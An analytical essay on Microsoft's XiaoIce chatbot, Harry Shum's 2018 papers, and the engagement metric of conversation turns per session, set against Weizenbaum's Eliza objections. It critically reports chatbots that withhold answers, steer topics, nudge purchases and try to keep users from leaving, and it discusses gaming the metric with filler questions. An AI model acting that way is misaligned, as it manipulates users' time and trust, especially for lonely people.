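# Harry Shum and XiaoIce: the 2018 paper "From Eliza to XiaoIce" and chatbots designed for emotional connection

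## Chatbots before 2018 and Harry Shum's part in XiaoIce

XiaoIce is a chatbot, a program that converses with people in text or speech. Microsoft released it in China in May 2014, mainly to keep its users company, and by early 2018 counted more than 100 million users. In January 2018 Harry Shum, who then ran Microsoft's AI and research group, and his colleagues Xiaodong He and Di Li published the reasoning behind it in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*. They used the term "social chatbot" for a program meant mainly as a companion, and proposed judging such programs by the average number of exchanges in a conversation. That December, Shum described how the system worked in a second paper, *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, written with Li Zhou, Jianfeng Gao and Di Li.

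Both papers trace XiaoIce back to Eliza, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. Weizenbaum came to see people's readiness to confide in his program as a danger, but Microsoft's designers built XiaoIce to encourage users to confide in it.

### Eliza

Eliza ran on an IBM mainframe that people used through a remote typewriter. The user typed a sentence and the program typed one back. To produce the reply, the program scanned the user's sentence from left to right for keywords, selected the one with the highest rank, and tried the templates listed under that keyword until one matched.

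In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) worked through the sentence "It seems that you hate me". One template under the keyword "you" looks for "you", then any number of words, then "me", so it splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template's rule drops the first piece, puts a stock phrase before the third, and swaps the pronouns to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The program copies "hate" unchanged and would have handled "admire" the same way.

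When the program found no keyword, it typed a remark with no content, such as "Please go on", or went back to something the user had typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "my boyfriend made me come here" near the start. Much later she types "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend. The question seems insightful, but the program had only stored a reworked copy of the earlier sentence and printed it when it found no keyword in her latest message.

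The keywords and rules sat in a separate file, the script, so the same program could hold other kinds of conversation. Weizenbaum also had scripts in Welsh and German. The famous script imitated a psychotherapist who followed Carl Rogers, who encouraged therapists to reflect their patients' words back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question. Weizenbaum stressed that the patient supplies this assumption, along with all the knowledge and insight they then credit to the listener.

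Historians have since questioned the popular picture of Eliza as a toy therapist. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum never set out to make a chatbot and instead wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a machine. That interest was already visible in his short 1962 article about a program that played a board game and gave an illusion of spontaneity. Working from the recovered source code, Berry, Ciston and colleagues also describe a more sophisticated system than the popular story allows in *Inventing ELIZA* (2025).

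People confided in Eliza, even when they knew it was a program. Weizenbaum's secretary had seen him build it, but when she tried it herself, she soon asked him to leave the room so that she could have some privacy, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*. At Stanford, a visiting computer scientist named Yershov tried a similar program, Doctor. He typed that he was tired from travelling, the program replied "Tell me about your family", and he went on to confide his worries about his wife and children in front of several onlookers. One of them was Pamela McCorduck, later a historian of AI. She felt that she had seen two minds connect, one human and one artificial, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*.

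### Weizenbaum's objection

Weizenbaum took some years to reach the opposite view. When he first published the story about his secretary, a year after the Eliza paper, he offered it as evidence of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. He did not yet dismiss the whole enterprise. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argued that absolute understanding is impossible for people as well as machines, and that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose.

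Even in the 1966 paper, however, Weizenbaum saw a danger in how easily people might trust the judgement of a machine that only seemed to understand them. He also wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, not whether they can keep a conversation going. Shum and his co-authors measured success by counting exchanges, which would not show understanding by Weizenbaum's test, but they meant the count to measure engagement and did not claim that it measured understanding.

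Weizenbaum set out his unease in a 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He wrote that brief contact with a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*). Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he argued, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". He wanted his colleagues to give up certain projects altogether, including any that would substitute a computer for a human function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", which describes companion chatbots well.

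Weizenbaum's main objection was about what computers *ought* to do, so it would apply even to a program much less crude than Eliza. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly and took it to claim that computers could never reason as well as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied this and pointed to a passage where he had declined to set any upper limit on machine intelligence. He did think that such an intelligence would remain alien to certain human concerns, because a computer does not grow up among people as a child does. McCarthy saw nothing wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what was lost in the process. He feared that patients who took their troubles to a computer would come to see themselves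 as mere objects, and that this view of people would harm human culture more than the treatment helped.

This is a prediction about culture, and Weizenbaum offered it as a belief, without data on patients. The opposing case was also serious. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, a friend of Weizenbaum's from Stanford, had worked at a large state mental hospital where, according to the radio programme 99% Invisible, patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month. Colby saw promise in Eliza for that reason. Someone who shares Weizenbaum's fear might still hesitate to tell those patients that they are better off with nothing than with a machine.

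Weizenbaum's doubts still have defenders. Suchman (2026), in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, argues that people make themselves understood by working out meaning together in an open-ended world, and that this ability is lost when translated into digital input, whatever the technique. Her claim is largely about what machines cannot do, so progress in AI challenges it more than it challenges Weizenbaum's claim about what they should not do. A chatbot that converses very well does not weaken his objection and may even strengthen it.

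Shum and colleagues mention none of this in their account of Eliza. They describe a program that matched patterns without understanding, note that many users believed they were talking to a real person, and list the program's narrow knowledge as its main technical limitation. The secretary and Yershov did not mistake Eliza for a person, and they seem much more like XiaoIce's users, most of whom presumably know that they are talking to a Microsoft product.

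### From Parry to Siri

The builders of the next chatbots did care about fooling people. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing had proposed what is now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Colby's own program, Parry, which Shum and his co-authors date to 1972, played a paranoid person. Like Eliza, it used hand-written rules, but it also had a simple model of its character's emotions, and its replies turned hostile when its anger score rose high enough. Shum and his co-authors say it was the first program to pass the Turing test. That claim deserves some caution, because answers that would seem odd from anyone else can seem natural from a paranoid person or, in Eliza's case, a therapist.

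Alice, which Richard Wallace began in 1995, let people write and customise their own scripts in a simple markup language. It won the Loebner Prize, an award for the most human-like program, in 2000, 2001 and 2004. It still failed the full Turing test. Shum and his colleagues thought this was partly because programs of its type could not keep a dialogue going for long.

Other researchers built systems to carry out tasks rather than to pass for human. From the 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA funded systems that took spoken requests about air travel and, later, helped people plan whole trips. In a typical system one component turned speech into words, another worked out what the user wanted, a third kept track of the dialogue and looked things up in a database, and the last two worded the answer and spoke it. Researchers could judge such a system by how often it completed the task.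 These systems worked well only when the user stuck to the subject.

Apple's Siri, released in 2011, brought this kind of help to the general public and handled a far wider range of requests. Microsoft's Cortana, Google Assistant and Amazon's Alexa followed. These assistants can answer a question about the weather or remind their owner, unprompted, to leave for a meeting. A good assistant of this kind does the job and ends the conversation as quickly as it can. Shum and colleagues say Siri's key limitation is its lack of emotional engagement with users. This criticism seems to assume that a conversational program should be a companion, even if people use it for tasks like booking restaurants.

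### XiaoIce, its sister bots and Shum

The name XiaoIce means "Little Ice" in one of the two papers and "Little Bing" in the other. Both translations fit, because the Chinese word for ice is *bing*, and Bing is Microsoft's search engine. Shum led its development from 2007 to 2013.

He had joined Microsoft's research arm in 1996 and moved to Beijing two years later as a founding member of its Chinese laboratory, which he eventually directed. According to Microsoft's profile of him, *Harry Shum*, he was executive vice president for AI and research until 1 March 2020, responsible for the company's overall AI strategy, Bing and other AI products, and Microsoft Research. The profile does not mention XiaoIce. He seems to have been involved as a senior executive who put his name to its rationale, while a Microsoft engineering group in Asia built the product. When Microsoft spun XiaoIce off as a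 separate company in July 2020, Shum became its chairman and Di Li its chief executive.

Microsoft soon took the idea abroad, releasing Rinna, the Japanese version, in 2015. Its first attempt in the United States was Tay, a chatbot it put on Twitter in March 2016. Users quickly found that they could get Tay to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day and apologised. Zo, a more guarded successor, appeared later that year. By 2018 Shum and colleagues were recommending that every social chatbot learn to filter out inappropriate material from users and avoid biased replies. Tay's public failure had shown why that was necessary, but Weizenbaum's worry was about private conversations that go well.

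### How a chatbot found its reply

Eliza's builder had to write every rule by hand. By the time of XiaoIce, engineers had two ways to get replies out of data.

The first was retrieval. Engineers collected pairs of messages and responses from conversations between people, for instance on social networks, and indexed each response under the message that had prompted it. Suppose a user writes "I failed my driving test". The system treats this as a search query and finds the stored messages most like it. One might be "Failed my driving test again", to which somebody once answered "Third time lucky". The system can then send that answer to the user. It will usually read naturally because a person wrote it, but that person was replying to somebody else, even if the user feels understood.

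Generation was the newer method. A neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, composed a new sentence. One part of the network, the encoder, turned the user's message and the recent conversation into lists of numbers. A second part, the decoder, used these to produce a reply one word at a time. In an example from Shum and colleagues, the message "hi dude" produces the reply "how are you". Engineers could also feed in other information, such as the user's apparent emotion, to steer the wording. A system could gather candidate replies by both methods and use another model to select one by ranking how well they suited the user's recorded interests.

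Today's chatbots mostly generate their replies with a large language model, a far bigger neural network trained on enormous amounts of text. The model can use a long stretch of the conversation each time it writes a reply.

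## Companionship as the goal and conversation length as the measure, 2018

*From Eliza to XiaoIce* argues that a chatbot can help meet people's need for affection and belonging. To do so, it must be good company, which takes social skills as well as knowledge. People want to keep talking to good company, so the paper measures a chatbot's success by the length of its conversations. Shum and colleagues then treat XiaoIce's long conversations as proof of its value to users. Most of this argument is plausible, but the last step is much weaker than the others, and several of the paper's own examples count against it.

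### Why a chatbot should be a companion

Shum and colleagues support their claim about needs by citing the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose 1943 theory of motivation placed love and belonging among the basic human needs. They conclude that building chatbots to address these needs "is of great value to our society". That conclusion follows only if talking to a chatbot meets those needs. A lonely person might feel better after an hour with XiaoIce but still have nobody to call when they are ill.

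Their evidence is feedback from users, who reported having a more positive outlook, feeling emotionally supported and feeling that they belonged. These reports deserve some weight, since users know best whether they felt supported. But Shum and colleagues do not say how many users reported this, how Microsoft asked them, or whether anybody felt worse. They also do not compare XiaoIce's users with similar people who spent the time some other way.

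"From Eliza to XiaoIce" also gives a more practical reason for wanting an emotional connection. Users who trust a chatbot tell it more about themselves, so it can serve them better. In Spencer's *Much more than a chatbot* (2018), an article for Microsoft's Asian news site, Di Li, the paper's third author, explained how his team acted on this. At the start, the team deliberately discarded data from requests for facts or simple commands and kept the data that would help build an attractive personality. Li said some users disliked the result, but many others stayed and began to treat XiaoIce as a friend. "This kind of data is very valuable for us," he said. By then users were sending so many gifts and cards that the team had set aside an office in Beijing to display them.

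Shum and colleagues call a chatbot's social abilities its EQ, or emotional quotient, and its knowledge and practical abilities its IQ. EQ starts with empathy, by which they mean that the program identifies the user's emotions from the conversation and tracks how they change, whether or not it feels anything itself. The program must also word its replies to suit the user, and keep a consistent personality so that users know what to expect and come to trust it. XiaoIce had the personality of a 19-year-old woman. Its IQ included memory, reasoning, image recognition and more than 180 skills, such as reporting the weather and writing poems.

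IQ and EQ are supposed to work together. When a user asks for the area of China, IQ supplies the answer, 3.71 million square miles, and EQ adds that this is about the size of the United States, a comparison chosen to be familiar to that user. When a user sends a photo of someone pretending to prop up the Leaning Tower of Pisa, XiaoIce offers to help hold it up. Naming the tower would be accurate but dull, because the user presumably already knows what it is.

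In another example, a user asks XiaoIce what time it is. Shum and colleagues explain that the program has the answer but withholds it to extend the chat and take it in "a more interesting direction". XiaoIce gives the time only at the end, then asks whether the user is planning a new trip. EQ made the answer more useful in the China example, but here it delayed the answer. The detour may help the program work out what the user wants, as Shum and colleagues say, but people who ask the time usually just want to be told it.

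However, the example fits the paper's definition of EQ. "From Eliza to XiaoIce" says that a chatbot with good social skills leaves the user feeling understood and "inspired to continue to converse with the bot". The paper therefore makes prolonging the conversation part of social skill before it discusses how to measure success, although social skill among people also includes noticing when somebody would like to stop.

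### Counting turns

A travel-booking system succeeds if it books the trip, but a companion has no such task to complete. Shum and colleagues also reject the Turing test, because a program could pass for human without engaging anyone emotionally. They propose conversation-turns per session, or CPS, instead. A turn is one exchange, a message from the user and the chatbot's reply, and a session is one continuous conversation. The formula is simple:

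CPS = total number of turns ÷ number of sessions

"From Eliza to XiaoIce" gives expected conversation lengths of 1 turn for a web search, 1 to 3 for a personal assistant, 3 to 7 for a system that handles tasks such as travel planning, and 10 or more for a social chatbot. XiaoIce averaged 23 turns in China.

Extra turns are undesirable in the first three kinds of system. A search engine that needs a second attempt has failed, and an assistant should ask at most one or two clarifying questions. Shum and colleagues count extra turns as a benefit for a social chatbot. But people also ask XiaoIce for the time and the weather, and its CPS rises if it takes more turns than necessary to answer. CPS also rises when XiaoIce misunderstands someone who then rephrases the question.

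The average also doesn't show how turns are distributed across sessions. Suppose four people each have one session with a chatbot, and three give up after 5 turns while the fourth goes on for 77. The average is 23 turns, the same as if all four had chatted for 23. Designers would need the median, or better, the whole distribution, to distinguish a chatbot that bores most people and absorbs one from a chatbot that holds everyone's interest for a while. If the three bored users then left for good and the fourth carried on as before, CPS would rise from 23 to 77, although the chatbot had lost three quarters of its users.

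The average conversation length also depends on when a session ends, which Shum and colleagues do not specify. If someone exchanges 10 messages with XiaoIce before lunch and 13 after, that could count as one session of 23 turns or two sessions averaging 11.5, depending on how long a silence the engineers allow. Comparing chatbots' averages means little unless they use the same rule for ending a session.

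CPS also does not measure how often people come back. By early 2018, XiaoIce had exchanged more than 30 billion turns with more than 100 million users, or roughly 300 turns per user since its release in 2014. At 23 turns a session, that is about 13 sessions each, or somewhat more if earlier sessions were shorter, which is a modest total for a companion. Presumably many people tried XiaoIce once or twice and far fewer talked to it constantly, but an average cannot show how large that second group was or how its members were doing.

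### From long conversations to value

Shum and colleagues write that the high CPS and the longest sessions "demonstrate the value of XiaoIce to users in their daily lives", but engagement alone doesn't establish that value. The same reasoning would show that slot machines are good for the people who spend longest at them. Long conversations are still some evidence of value, because people who find a chatbot tedious or upsetting can close the app. How people choose to spend their time may well be better evidence than what they tell a company's survey.

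The longest session with XiaoIce lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns, or about one every 15 seconds. Its sister bots' records were 2,418 turns in just over 17 hours for Rinna in Japan and 2,791 turns in nearly 24 hours for Zo in the United States. Shum and colleagues do not say who these users were or what they talked about. The XiaoIce session could have come from friends sharing an account, somebody trying to set a record, or someone in great distress. If the engineers allowed long silences within a session, the user may have slept. Only some of these possibilities would reflect well on XiaoIce, and none is good evidence about ordinary users' daily lives.

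Shum still cited the record in *Explaining AI* (2020), a talk posted by the venture capital firm a16z. He joked about the user who had chatted for over 29 hours: "I guess some people just have too much time." He also said that EQ was important because it would help chatbots "extend the length of conversation". The 2018 argument had treated long conversations as evidence that a chatbot was meeting emotional needs, but in the talk Shum gave longer conversations as the reason for giving chatbots emotional skills.

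### Steering the conversation

A chatbot can also make conversations longer by influencing what people talk about. Shum and colleagues recommend a technique called topic guidance, so that the topic does not drift at random or depend entirely on the user. The system represents each sentence as a point in a space where sentences on similar topics lie close together. The designers pick a target region of that space, and at every turn the system favours the possible replies closest to it. Suppose the target is music and a user writes that work is boring. "What do you do?" and "Do you listen to anything while you work?" would both be natural replies, but topic guidance favours the second. Over several turns, the conversation reaches the topic the designers chose without any single reply having to seem pushy.

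Shum and colleagues describe steering users toward a "positive, desired topic", but don't say who desires it. Steering someone away from gloomy thoughts could be kind, but the same method would work equally well for a topic that suited an advertiser.

"From Eliza to XiaoIce" uses as its main example of EQ a conversation between XiaoIce and a woman at half past midnight on 13 July 2016, which lasted 31 minutes and 34 turns. According to the paper, she was tired and wanted a casual chat, and XiaoIce detected that she felt lost and tried to cheer her up. Her mood improved, and when it dipped again, XiaoIce asked more questions "instead of ending the chat". She began to confide in it about her love life. By the end, the paper reports, she felt much better and complimented the program.

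The original Chinese conversation, printed in an appendix, begins a little differently. In her first message, the woman writes that she is waiting for a late ride and is quite tired, and she wishes XiaoIce good night. XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet. The English account leaves out her good night, though she may well have welcomed the reply, since she had addressed the message to XiaoIce and was still waiting for her ride. Later she describes the boyfriend she wants, someone who would understand and love her and for whom she would give everything in return. At one point XiaoIce replies that the warm feeling of being looked after and cared about is addictive.

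The conversation is sympathetic for a program of its time, and she may well have gone to bed happier. But the evidence for this is mostly the labels "happy" and "love", which XiaoIce's own emotion detector assigned. Nobody seems to have asked her the next day whether she was glad she had stayed up, or whether she had felt any better about finding a boyfriend. She had said she wanted something that was mutual, and XiaoIce could provide at most one side of it.

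An example from Rinna shows a commercial use for these skills. When a user says they are very hungry, Rinna suggests a snack. The user wonders what kind, and Rinna names a crisp biscuit as its favourite. The user is tempted. Rinna adds that the biscuit is coconut-flavoured and tells the user to ask for a coupon, supplied by a grocery store, which the user does.

The user had said only that they were hungry. Rinna introduced the biscuit, praised it and supplied the words for requesting the coupon. According to Shum and colleagues, Rinna waited to offer the coupon until the user's intention had become "specific and clear", and so recommended something only when the user truly needed it, but Rinna had largely created that intention itself. A human shop assistant might do the same, and little was at stake here, but a shop assistant has usually not spent months as the customer's confidant.

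Shum and colleagues report, without giving figures, that Rinna's coupons led to far more purchases than coupons from other channels. In his a16z talk, Shum described an experiment with Lawson, a Japanese chain of shops, in which a chatbot built on XiaoIce's technology handed out a million coupons in 13 hours. In the next four days, he said, the in-store conversion rate reached 40%. This business success gave Microsoft and its partners a reason to want long, trusting conversations whether or not users benefited.

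### What the paper says about ethics

"From Eliza to XiaoIce" discusses ethics only briefly. Shum and colleagues call for content filters and unbiased replies, which Tay's failure had shown to be necessary, and ask that a chatbot's replies comply with both universal and local ethical standards. At the end of the paper, they also call for ethical guidelines for AI systems and fail-safe mechanisms to ensure that these systems do not harm anyone, "physically or mentally". They write that designers of social chatbots have a particular responsibility because of their products' reach and influence, and should evaluate features thoroughly and adjust them as they learn from users.

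Mental harm could include emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for comfort so much that it harms the user or displaces other people. Shum and colleagues never discuss it. Since July 2026, Chinese rules have banned AI services that lead to it, as Sixth Tone reported in *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Shum and colleagues also do not say what a fail-safe mechanism would do. They present a session that reached its 29th hour as an achievement, but any sensible mechanism would have intervened long before then. A simple one might suggest a break after a few hours, which would have reduced CPS.

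### Shum on responsibility since 2018

In the same month as the XiaoIce paper, Shum and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote the foreword to Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018). They proposed that AI systems should be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent, and accountable. They wondered whether programmers should take something like the Hippocratic oath, and said it was unrealistic to expect principles to be enough without laws. They also wrote that what matters is "what computers should do", and not only what they can do. Weizenbaum had based his objection to computer therapists on the same distinction.

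The foreword also promised that AI would help people do more with "one of our most precious commodities: time", through an assistant that would take over routine chores and free people for more productive and creative things. This is hard to reconcile with counting a 29-hour chat as a benefit. Company could be a good use of the time people save, but that depends heavily on whether the company is good for them.

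The specific risks Shum talked about were usually bias, misinformation and decisions that nobody could explain. He told Axios that he would like AI systems to pass tests for bias before release, as products already did for accessibility, but that "we're not there yet" (*Microsoft tries to write the book on AI*, 2018). By March 2019 he expected Microsoft to add an ethics review to its pre-release checks "one day very soon" (GeekWire, *Microsoft to add AI ethics to product checklist*, 2019).

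He made that promise at EmTech Digital, a conference in San Francisco, where he urged companies to "engineer responsibility into the very fabric of the technology". According to MIT Technology Review's *Tech companies must anticipate the looming risks as AI gets creative*, he warned that the challenges would grow as AI became better at reading emotions and holding sophisticated conversations. His team had spent years building these abilities into XiaoIce, but the dangers he saw in them were fake audio, images and video, and the spread of propaganda. He also accepted that self-regulation would not be enough.

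He remained publicly enthusiastic about emotional AI while giving these warnings. In a 2018 blog post quoted by Spencer, he wrote that AI would need to "balance the smarts of IQ with EQ", because people communicate through tone of voice, word play and humour as well as facts. He also told Microsoft's news site that XiaoIce had had over 30 billion conversations with 100 million "friends". In the January paper, 30 billion was the number of turns. At 23 turns per conversation, he had overstated the number of conversations more than twentyfold.

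Shum's a16z talk was divided the same way. He presented XiaoIce's long conversations and the Lawson coupons as successes, then described bias and models too complex to explain as AI's "serious challenges". His example was a system that classified a person as a teacher when the biography said "she" and as an attorney when it said "he". A chatbot without either problem could still keep a lonely person up all night.

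Shum has since become council chairman of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In an interview with HKUST (2026), he advised students to get to know one another while on campus. In the AI era, he said, "it's tempting to think you can do everything alone or with technology", but people have to collaborate, empathise and "engage with real people". He was talking about education and careers and did not mention XiaoIce or companion chatbots.

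## How XiaoIce was built for long-term engagement, 2018 to 2020

Shum's second paper on XiaoIce, *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, describes a system that Microsoft's engineers tuned to raise CPS, the average number of turns in a session, along with the number of active users. Li Zhou, Shum and their colleagues posted the paper online in December 2018, revised it substantially in September 2019 and published it in *Computational Linguistics* in 2020. XiaoIce's conversations became much longer, but all of the reported growth came before the engineers added the empathy module that the authors credit with strengthening its bond with users. The paper includes no measure of whether users were better off.

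### Conversation as a Markov decision process

Zhou and colleagues describe a conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for making a series of choices under uncertainty. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything relevant from the past. A policy, written a = π(s), is a rule that picks an action a in each state s. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

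For XiaoIce, the state is a summary of the conversation so far. The chatbot makes its choice at two levels. A top-level policy picks a skill, such as general chat, music chat or ticket booking, and a lower-level policy belonging to that skill picks the replies. The user's response then supplies a reward and a new state. The authors equate the total reward with expected CPS but don't write out the reward for a single turn. The simplest choice that fits is one point per turn. If a session lasts T turns, then:

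expected total reward = E[1 + 1 + … + 1] = E[T] = expected CPS

The working version of XiaoIce relies on a set of skills and triggers rather than an algorithm that solves this process. An ordinary text message goes to a component called Core Chat, and particular cues trigger other skills. A photo triggers a comment on the image, a question about the weather triggers the weather skill, and an extremely negative message triggers a skill called "Comforting Me for 33 Days". Some triggers are trained models and others are keyword rules, and engineers wrote the policies inside most skills by hand. If several skills are triggered at once, the system chooses by confidence scores, preset priorities and context.

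Zhou and colleagues admit that the value of a unified framework "remains to be proved". They say they could have trained the parts together if they had known how to model the "intrinsic rewards" that make people want to talk. Still, the formal model is a fair description of what the engineers were doing, since they had the same target as an algorithm would, though they worked more slowly. They ran A/B tests, giving a new feature to some users and not others, and judged the results by CPS and the number of active users.

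### One message through the system

One of the paper's sample users is a man who is nervous about singing lead in a company competition. XiaoIce tells him that its idol, Ashin of the band Mayday, is a lead singer too. A little later he writes, "You like Ashin that much, huh?"

The system first rewrites each message so that it makes sense on its own. This one needs no change, but when the man next says he neither likes nor dislikes "him", the system replaces "him" with "Ashin". When XiaoIce offers to send a song and he answers "Okay", the system expands this to "Okay, send *The Time Machine*".

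Next, classifiers fill in a list of labels about the user, called the query empathy vector. As transcribed in the 2019 revision, it records that the topic is music and Ashin, that the man's mood has gone from sad and nervous to neutral, and that he is a quiet, serious salesman of 25. Hand-written heuristics then fill in a second list, the response empathy vector, which describes the reply XiaoIce should look for. The reply should stay on the topic, sound happy and positive, and suit an 18-year-old female character who is reliable, sympathetic and affectionate.

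The engineers chose this character after collecting millions of people's conversations and marking each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether they swore, bullied others or made inappropriate requests. Most of the "desired" people were young women, so XiaoIce became a young woman. This inference seems strange, because people who are polite online would not necessarily make good companions for lonely strangers.

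Three generators then propose replies:

- The first searches stored pairs of messages and responses and returns up to 400 candidates. By May 2018 the store included more than 30 billion pairs from XiaoIce's own conversations, and 70% of its replies came from these.
- The second is a neural network that writes up to 20 new replies.
- The third searches sentences from public lectures and news reports, and returns up to 400 more. It adds related topics to the search, so "tell me about Beijing" also brings up the Great Wall and Beijing snacks.

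The neural network combines the two empathy vectors, e_Q for the user and e_R for the reply, into a single vector v:

v = σ(W_Qᵀe_Q + W_Rᵀe_R)

W_Q and W_R are tables of weights the network learns from examples, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The network uses v again for every word it generates, which helps keep its replies in character. An ordinary network gave its age as 16 in one reply and 18 in another. XiaoIce's network always gave 18, and when a user asked whether it had been 18 last year too, it replied that it had wished to stay 18 forever.

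Finally, a ranker scores each candidate on how well it fits the message, the whole conversation and the response empathy vector. For stored pairs, the score also reflects how closely the original message resembles the new one. The system then picks at random among the candidates that score above a threshold. The man received the reply "Why not? You don't like him?"

### What counted as a good reply

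The ranker learned from 50,000 dialogues that people had labelled on a scale from 0 to 2. A reply scored 0 if it was irrelevant or lacked empathy and was likely to end the conversation. It scored 1 if it was acceptable and likely to keep the conversation going. It scored 2 if it was empathetic, fit XiaoIce's character, delighted the user and was likely to "drive the conversation".

The 2019 revision gives examples of this scoring. When a user says they have a stomach ache, replying that exercise is good for you scores 0, asking about drinking hot water scores 1, and saying "Come and talk to me", with advice to distract yourself, scores 2. When a user has failed an exam, "Don't worry, try it next time" scores 1 and the joke "At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass" scores 2.

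The joke is livelier, and many people would prefer it, but hot water is common advice for a stomach ache in China, so a question about it is at least relevant. The scale has a deeper problem, because it combines kindness and the likelihood of a further message in one number. It has no obvious score for a reply such as "That sounds bad, please go and see a doctor," which could be the kindest one available and also end the conversation.

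For comments on photos, the engineers dropped human judgement. They trained that skill on 28 million images and computed the ratings of 1 and 2 automatically from how often users had followed up on a comment, so a comment counted as good if people answered it.

### What the tests found

The hybrid system produced better replies on the engineers' own scale. In a comparison on several thousand dialogues, three judges gave it an average of 1.09, against 0.87 for stored pairs alone and 0.40 for the neural network alone, though 23% of its replies scored 0. In live tests, adding the neural network and the search of lectures and news raised Core Chat's CPS by 0.5 in two weeks. Image comments doubled CPS in conversations that contained images.

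Another 0.5 came from a topic manager, which the engineers tested for a month. It changes the subject when XiaoIce has run out of things to say or the user seems bored, for example when they start answering "OK" or "I see". Zhou and colleagues say that in the conversation about Ashin, XiaoIce brought up *The Time Machine* after detecting that the man was about to leave. Their evidence is that he had written "Ah! Boring" and "Okay, I am going to bed". The word they translate as "boring", *yumen*, is closer to "feeling low", and someone who goes to bed may just be tired. The man restarted the conversation himself by asking about Ashin, but the example shows that the designers treated going to bed as a sign of losing interest.

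In an A/B test on users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, the empathy module made no significant difference to CPS, but the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. The authors concluded that the module had substantially strengthened XiaoIce's emotional connections. However, they give no active-user figure for a group without the module, so the reported results don't show that it caused the rise. They released the module in July 2018 as part of a new generation of XiaoIce, so publicity or other new features could have attracted many of these users. They also define active users as subscribed users, which would include people who subscribed, sent one message and never returned.

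The history of XiaoIce's CPS raises a similar doubt:

| Generation | Launch | CPS | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | Text chat from stored replies |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | More platforms, question answering |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | Images and voice, launch in Japan |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | Real-time vision, music and film chat, launch in the US |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | Neural network, two-way voice calls |
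| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | Empathy module, control of smart devices |

CPS nearly tripled between the second and third generations, when XiaoIce still relied on stored replies. It had already reached 23 before the neural network and the empathy module were added, and it stayed there. Zhou and colleagues say the empathy module kept CPS up while engineers added tasks such as controlling lights, which involve short conversations. That may be right, but the averages aren't enough to confirm it. Images, voice and a change in the mix of users look like better explanations for most of the growth.

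The number of users is also hard to interpret. "The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce" gives 660 million for July 2018, but "From Eliza to XiaoIce" had given only "more than 100 million" that January. If the larger figure is right, the average user had about two sessions in four years, rather than the 13 or so implied by 100 million users. Millions may still have formed the long relationships that the later paper describes.

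### Longer than human conversation

Zhou and colleagues report that XiaoIce averaged 23 conversation turns per session (CPS), compared with 9 for human conversations and 14.6 for the latest Amazon Alexa systems. The human figure comes from their own user study, but they don't say who took part, whom the participants talked to or when a conversation counted as over. Close friends who message each other all day might have a low CPS because their sessions are short. A higher CPS also doesn't necessarily mean better company. Zhou and colleagues would presumably deny that XiaoIce is more than twice as good company as a person, even though its CPS is more than twice as high.

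The Alexa figure comes from Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*, a report on a competition between university teams. Anyone in the United States with an Alexa device could say "let's chat" and reach one of eight student-built bots, whose makers had to stay anonymous. The conversations were spoken and had a median length of 2 minutes 18 seconds, and the device asked for a rating afterwards. Many users had come because of Amazon's promotions. XiaoIce's users mostly typed, and could return to the same character for years. It is not very surprising that an established product held people longer than a set of experimental bots did.

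An outside test was less favorable to XiaoIce. For *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Google researchers had 29 Mandarin speakers hold 119 conversations with XiaoIce and asked other Mandarin speakers to judge each reply. The judges found 45% of the replies sensible, compared with 97% in conversations between people, and 17% specific to what the user had said. The test was somewhat unfair to XiaoIce because most of the volunteers shared one account, which confused its memory of the user, and Weibo was then running a limited version. The researchers also point out that Microsoft had designed XiaoIce for long-term engagement, with conversation as only one part of the product.

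Even allowing generously for these problems, many of XiaoIce's replies probably made little sense. Its conversations could still be long, because people often enjoy odd replies or stay to see what comes next. In one sample conversation, a woman says she doesn't want to dream about a certain man, XiaoIce answers that this means her boyfriend's career is secure, and the woman continues for another dozen turns.

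### The defence against gaming

The authors knew that a chatbot could inflate CPS by repeatedly asking questions like "what do you mean?" to get a few more turns out of each conversation. They therefore averaged CPS over millions of users and a long period, typically one to six months. Users soon tire of an evasive bot, they argue, so the trick would eventually lower both CPS and the number of active users. A useful skill, such as giving a quick weather report, shortens the day's conversation but gives people a reason to come back.

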